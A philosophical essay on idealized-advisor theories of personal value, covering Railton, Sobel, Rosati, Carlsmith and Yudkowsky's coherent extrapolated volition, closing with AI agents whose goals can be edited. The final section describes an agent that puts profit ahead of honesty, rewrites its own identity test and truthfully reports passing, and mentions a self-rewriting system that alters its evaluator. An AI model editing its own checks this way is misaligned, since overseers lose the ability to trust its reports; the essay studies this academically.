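These examples show that people are open to some changes but not others. A man who would be glad to acquire a taste for opera might refuse a treatment that would end his love for his son. The argument from the shelf of pills is convincing about values like that love, as long as he knows what each pill does. He is least likely to know this about a pill that greatly increases his intelligence, because he may not yet be able to follow the reasoning it will lead him to. He would take it to understand more and discover only later how it had changed his values. Contraception similarly changed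 what people valued about sex, although they used it to avoid pregnancy.

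## Whether an idealized self still speaks for the person

A person could try to consult a wiser version of herself without becoming that version. Suppose Ruth, the bus driver, doesn't take the intelligence pill but asks what she would want for herself if she had taken it and knew all the relevant facts. According to idealizing theories of value, the answer determines what is good for her.

### What the advisor wants for her

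These theories start from the fact that people often want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing the marriage would be doomed. People can also have no desire for something they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted. So philosophers since Henry Sidgwick in the 1870s have looked to what a person would want if she were better informed.

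But simply asking what the informed person wants gives odd results. In a 2013 article, crazy88 (a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong) and a co-author point out that looking up a film's start time may be good for someone who wants to see it. A fully informed version of him wouldn't want to look it up, because he would already know it.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed person would want for the uninformed one. A person's good, he wrote, is "what he would want himself to want" if he thought about his actual situation in an ideal state of mind. He would think "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He would also be "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", which means that he would not reason badly or choose poor means to his ends. If Ruth+ is the idealized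 version of Ruth, the formula becomes:

*X is good for Ruth if and only if Ruth+, considering Ruth's actual situation, would want Ruth to want X.*

Zhuang argues against the account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* but states it in much the same way. Ruth+ may have learned higher mathematics and long for a hard problem to work on, but she knows that Ruth would find the problem tedious, so she would not want Ruth to work on it. Connie Rosati, one of the main critics of such views, calls them Ideal Advisor theories.

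On these theories, a thing is good for Ruth *because* Ruth+ would want it for her, so Ruth+, unlike an ordinary advisor, cannot be mistaken about what is good for her. Most of the objections are to this claim, which is much stronger than the claim that wise advice is worth having.

### An AI that acts on the model

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on a model of this kind, built for humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we want to be. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, the AI would act only to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, though they might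 never agree on pizza toppings.

A commenter on the 2013 article describes how the model would handle a simple case. A man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The AI builds a model of how he makes decisions, replaces his belief about the glass with its own more accurate one, and runs the model again. The modeled man now refuses the glass, so the AI gives the real man water. This works only if the AI can separate what he wants from what he believes. The commenter expects that to be hard, because an accurate model of a human mind would be very messy.

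As crazy88 and the co-author note, Yudkowsky offers a way for an AI to find out roughly what people value, whereas Railton defines what is good for them. Yudkowsky's method might therefore remain useful even if it gave a few wrong answers, which would be enough to refute a definition. It still faces large practical difficulties, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two: nobody knows how to write such a program, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky expected his account to be out of date in about a month, and then added a note that this had happened after two days.

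### Too many lives for one viewpoint

To advise Ruth well, Ruth+ has to know what each life open to Ruth would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how anyone could know this. He thought that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. In his example, someone who has already kissed many people cannot find out what kissing this person would have been like as a first kiss.

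Amnesia seems the most promising way around this. Ruth+ might live as a nun and forget it, live as a gambler and forget that too, and so on through every possible life, then recover all her memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life can be very different from living it. If Ruth+ remembers both lives, her memories of gambling may change how she sees the prayer, so that she can no longer tell what it was worth to the nun. The procedure might also drive her insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because perhaps nobody similar enough to Ruth to advise her could stay sane through it.

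Ruth+ would also change over time. She might recommend one thing this year and the opposite next year, and it seems arbitrary to pick one year's advice. Sobel's last worry is that Ruth+ might conclude that Ruth would be better off dead. Having known a far richer existence, Ruth+ could see Ruth's life as a healthy person might see the prospect of living with severe brain damage. She would then judge how far Ruth's life falls short of that richer existence rather than whether it is good for Ruth.

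In reply, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Ruth, developed from different starting points along different paths, and give some of them seats. These versions would vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live every life, so there is no need for amnesia, and the vote combines the conflicting advice.

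But no member would have experienced all the lives she votes on, and members might still look down on Ruth's life. If most of the possible lives drove her insane, a randomly chosen parliament would have an insane majority. The simulated Ruths might also be people whose own welfare matters. An AI might do well enough using such a parliament as evidence of what is good for Ruth, but it is much harder to believe that the parliament's vote makes something good for her.

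### Whether Ruth should listen

Rosati argued in 1995 that even if Ruth+ could hold every life in view, her judgments might still have no authority over Ruth. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the paper, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Full information might alter Ruth so much that this connection breaks. Railton's formula ensures that Ruth+ thinks about Ruth's situation, but a mother can also think carefully about her grown son's situation and still want something for him that has nothing to do with what he wants from life.

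Rosati also thinks that full-information theories cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motivations. Ruth might have an ideal of becoming more adventurous even though nearly everything that currently moves her favors caution. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are among a person's motivations, so an idealization of Ruth would include this one. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the ideal should get against her caution, which someone has to decide before Ruth+ can exist.

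### Two procedures, two sets of values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about this difficulty in 2021. He had regarded an idealizing theory as something like his best guess about value, but was troubled by what he called its circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies. He would agree with his larger self if he went through the process that created it, but he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so he needs some way to tell a good process from a bad one.

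Another of his examples shows why this is difficult. In it, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. One idealization procedure would have him read everything, since his idealized self is supposed to be fully informed, while another would leave out whatever he now regards as brainwashing.

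| Procedure | Values at the end | What he then thinks of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | Egoism | It showed him a better way to live |
| Leave out what he now regards as brainwashing | Altruism | It would have corrupted him |

If each idealized version of a person approves of the procedure that produced it, their approval cannot settle which procedure was right. Even two procedures with the same reading list might produce different values if they used a different order, and ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders.

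People who hold these theories usually deny that facts alone can settle what anyone should want for its own sake. If they are right, full information would not be enough to remove the disagreement. A woman who knew everything would still have to decide whether loyalty to her family matters more than fairness to strangers.

The theory becomes circular when someone has to choose the idealization procedure. If Ruth chooses it by her current standards, she cannot be wrong about it, although the theory was supposed to explain how she can be wrong about what is valuable. If Ruth+ chooses it, we must already know which procedure produces Ruth+. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one people would pick by using the best voting system. Extra checks only postpone the problem. If ten copies of Ruth reviewed each step for a thousand years, one could still ask why there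 were not a hundred.

Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean the habit of always looking to some other self for the answer. Suppose Ruth+ tries to live by the rule that she should do whatever she would do with full information. She already has full information, so she asks herself what she would do. She would do what she should, but the rule defines that as whatever she would do. Because this reasoning is circular, at some point she just has to choose.

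Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisors, and that the actual person decides how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. But Carlsmith still thinks people can be mistaken about value. Someone who spent their life eating bricks would be making a mistake, even if their plausible idealized selves disagreed about much else, because hardly any of those selves would want that life.

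Some people would defer to idealization anyway because they think they have nothing to lose. They reason that if different procedures agree, they will learn what is valuable, and if the procedures disagree, no outcome is better than any other. One of Carlsmith's readers objects that only people without firm convictions have nothing to lose. Ruth is sure that her brother's children matter, and she could lose that conviction to a procedure that has no special claim to be right.

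### Letting the actual person decide

One way to keep the advisor close to the person is to allow only improvements that she would accept now. Ruth might agree to learn more facts and get over old grudges, but refuse anything that would end her concern for the children. This reply uses the endorsement criterion, or chained endorsement if each improved self approves the next improvement. But it would protect Ruth's errors as well as her convictions. A woman with anorexia could refuse every improvement that threatened her wish to be thin, and her idealized self might then advise her to starve.

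Another reply, from 2022, accepts that a person has many idealized selves and lets her choose among them. Its example is Greenie, a woman who wants what most people want and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her idealized selves include a conservationist, a marine biologist and an eco-terrorist, all consistent and fully informed.

Greenie could follow the idealized self most like her present self, an approach taken from the core-values criterion. But it is unclear whether to measure likeness by how many of her values that self keeps, how strong those values are or how long she has held them. Another problem is that she turned to idealized selves because her present self might be mistaken, so it would be odd to prefer the one that had changed least.

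The idealized selves could instead vote. Suppose there are five of them, and each gives two points to its favorite career, one to the next and none to the last. Two rank eco-terrorist first, conservationist second and marine biologist third. Two have the reverse order. The fifth ranks conservationist first, marine biologist second and eco-terrorist third.

| Career | First places | Points |
|---|---|---|
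| Conservationist | 1 | 6 |
| Marine biologist | 2 | 5 |
| Eco-terrorist | 2 | 4 |

The conservationist wins on points, though the other two would have tied if only first places counted. Some voting rule could probably always produce a winner. But Greenie could fully understand the result and still have no inclination to act on it, since the result depends on the scoring rule and on voters whose reasons contradict one another. People who base value on desire usually want a closer connection between what is good for a person and what can motivate her.

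Under the 2022 proposal, therefore, Greenie should do what her chosen idealized self would want her to do. Her choice is the one she would make if she could survey all her idealized selves. She entrusts her life to that self, as someone might appoint a trustee. She may pick the most familiar one, or suddenly realize that the eco-terrorist is what she has been looking for. This reply combines endorsement with a self-directed process, because the new values have authority over Greenie through her own choice. She can't switch trustees whenever she likes, because her later idealized selves will take account of her earlier commitment.

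The actual Greenie can make the final choice, even though her ignorance was the reason to idealize her, because all the candidates are already free of error. This deals with her ignorance, but not with conflict within the person choosing. A DBS patient might pick one trustee with the stimulator on and another with it off. Her doctors would then again have to decide which state should choose, and the idealized selves could not help them, since both choices would be equally free of error.

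### Sobel's defense of idealization

In later work, Sobel answers a more basic challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desire should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Cleaning a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, that reason would disappear. Similarly, improving Ruth's desires makes sense if they are meant to track an independent truth about her good, but on these theories there is no such truth.

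Sobel replies that Ruth's desires can track something else, namely what her options would really be like. If she wants something only because she has a false picture of it, then in a sense she does not want it at all. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavors and vary the order, without having any particular answer in mind.

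He also says that informed desires need not seem alien. Few people feel threatened when they ask locals which restaurants are good, even though the answer may change what they want to eat.

This defense draws on the coherence account. An informed desire belongs to Ruth because it is what her existing likes and concerns would lead her to want if she understood her options accurately.

The defense is convincing when a person has misjudged what she would enjoy, but less so in the case of the egoist novel. The altruist may have understood what an egoist's life was like before he read the novel, in which case it changed what he cares about without correcting a mistake. Sobel's defense also makes his own 1994 objection more damaging. He accepts that if idealization is meant to show a person accurately what each option would be like, an idealization that cannot do this loses its rationale. He does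 not claim to have solved the problem of the first kisses.

### Agents whose memories and goals can be edited

Engineers can actually make some of these changes to artificial agents, by copying an agent, returning it to an earlier state or moving its memories to a new model. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, distinguish preserving an agent's memories, beliefs and goals from preserving the role these play in its decisions. Suppose an agent describes itself as liking chocolate and usually chooses it over other foods. After a move to a new model, it still describes itself this way but no longer chooses chocolate. Its self-description has stopped guiding what it does, much as an apathetic patient may keep his values but no longer act on them.

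Yoshizawa and Kanai propose to test for this by editing an agent's records one item at a time. Researchers could make one of the agent's promises appear to be another agent's, and then see whether the original agent still keeps it when doing so interferes with its other goals. If the edit changes only what the agent reports about itself, seeing the promise as its own had little effect on its behavior.

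Unlike the process view, their criterion gives no independent weight to how an agent came to be the way it is. If a stranger copied an agent's memories and goals into a new agent, and these guided it as they had guided the original, both would count as the same self. History can still matter to whether a change was harmful, because an agent that revised its goals after completing a project might later express the same contentment as one whose objections engineers had erased.

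Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers an agent that can rewrite its own test for whether it is still the same. Suppose an agent counts itself as unchanged as long as it puts honesty first. If it can edit everything except this test, the test will show when it no longer puts honesty first. If it can also edit the test, it might put profit first, rewrite the test to match and correctly report that it passes.

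Perrier expresses this in algebra, where *U* is the operation that updates the agent and *D* is the operation that distinguishes its features from one another. If *UD* = *DU*, the order makes no difference, so the distinctions survive the update. If *UD* ≠ *DU*, the update disturbs them, and a self-description built from them will also change, except in special cases where the effects cancel out. An agent that can modify itself this thoroughly generally has no feature that every operation leaves unchanged, so it counts as the same agent only relative to a standard that someone has decided to hold fixed.

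Existing systems do not go this far. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself, also alters part of the framework that evaluates its new versions, but Perrier notes that some of the structure stays fixed. Developers of ordinary software keep a version history outside the program. If an agent could not edit such a history, the history could show that the agent had changed its own test of identity, as a record made before surgery can show that a patient's values have changed.
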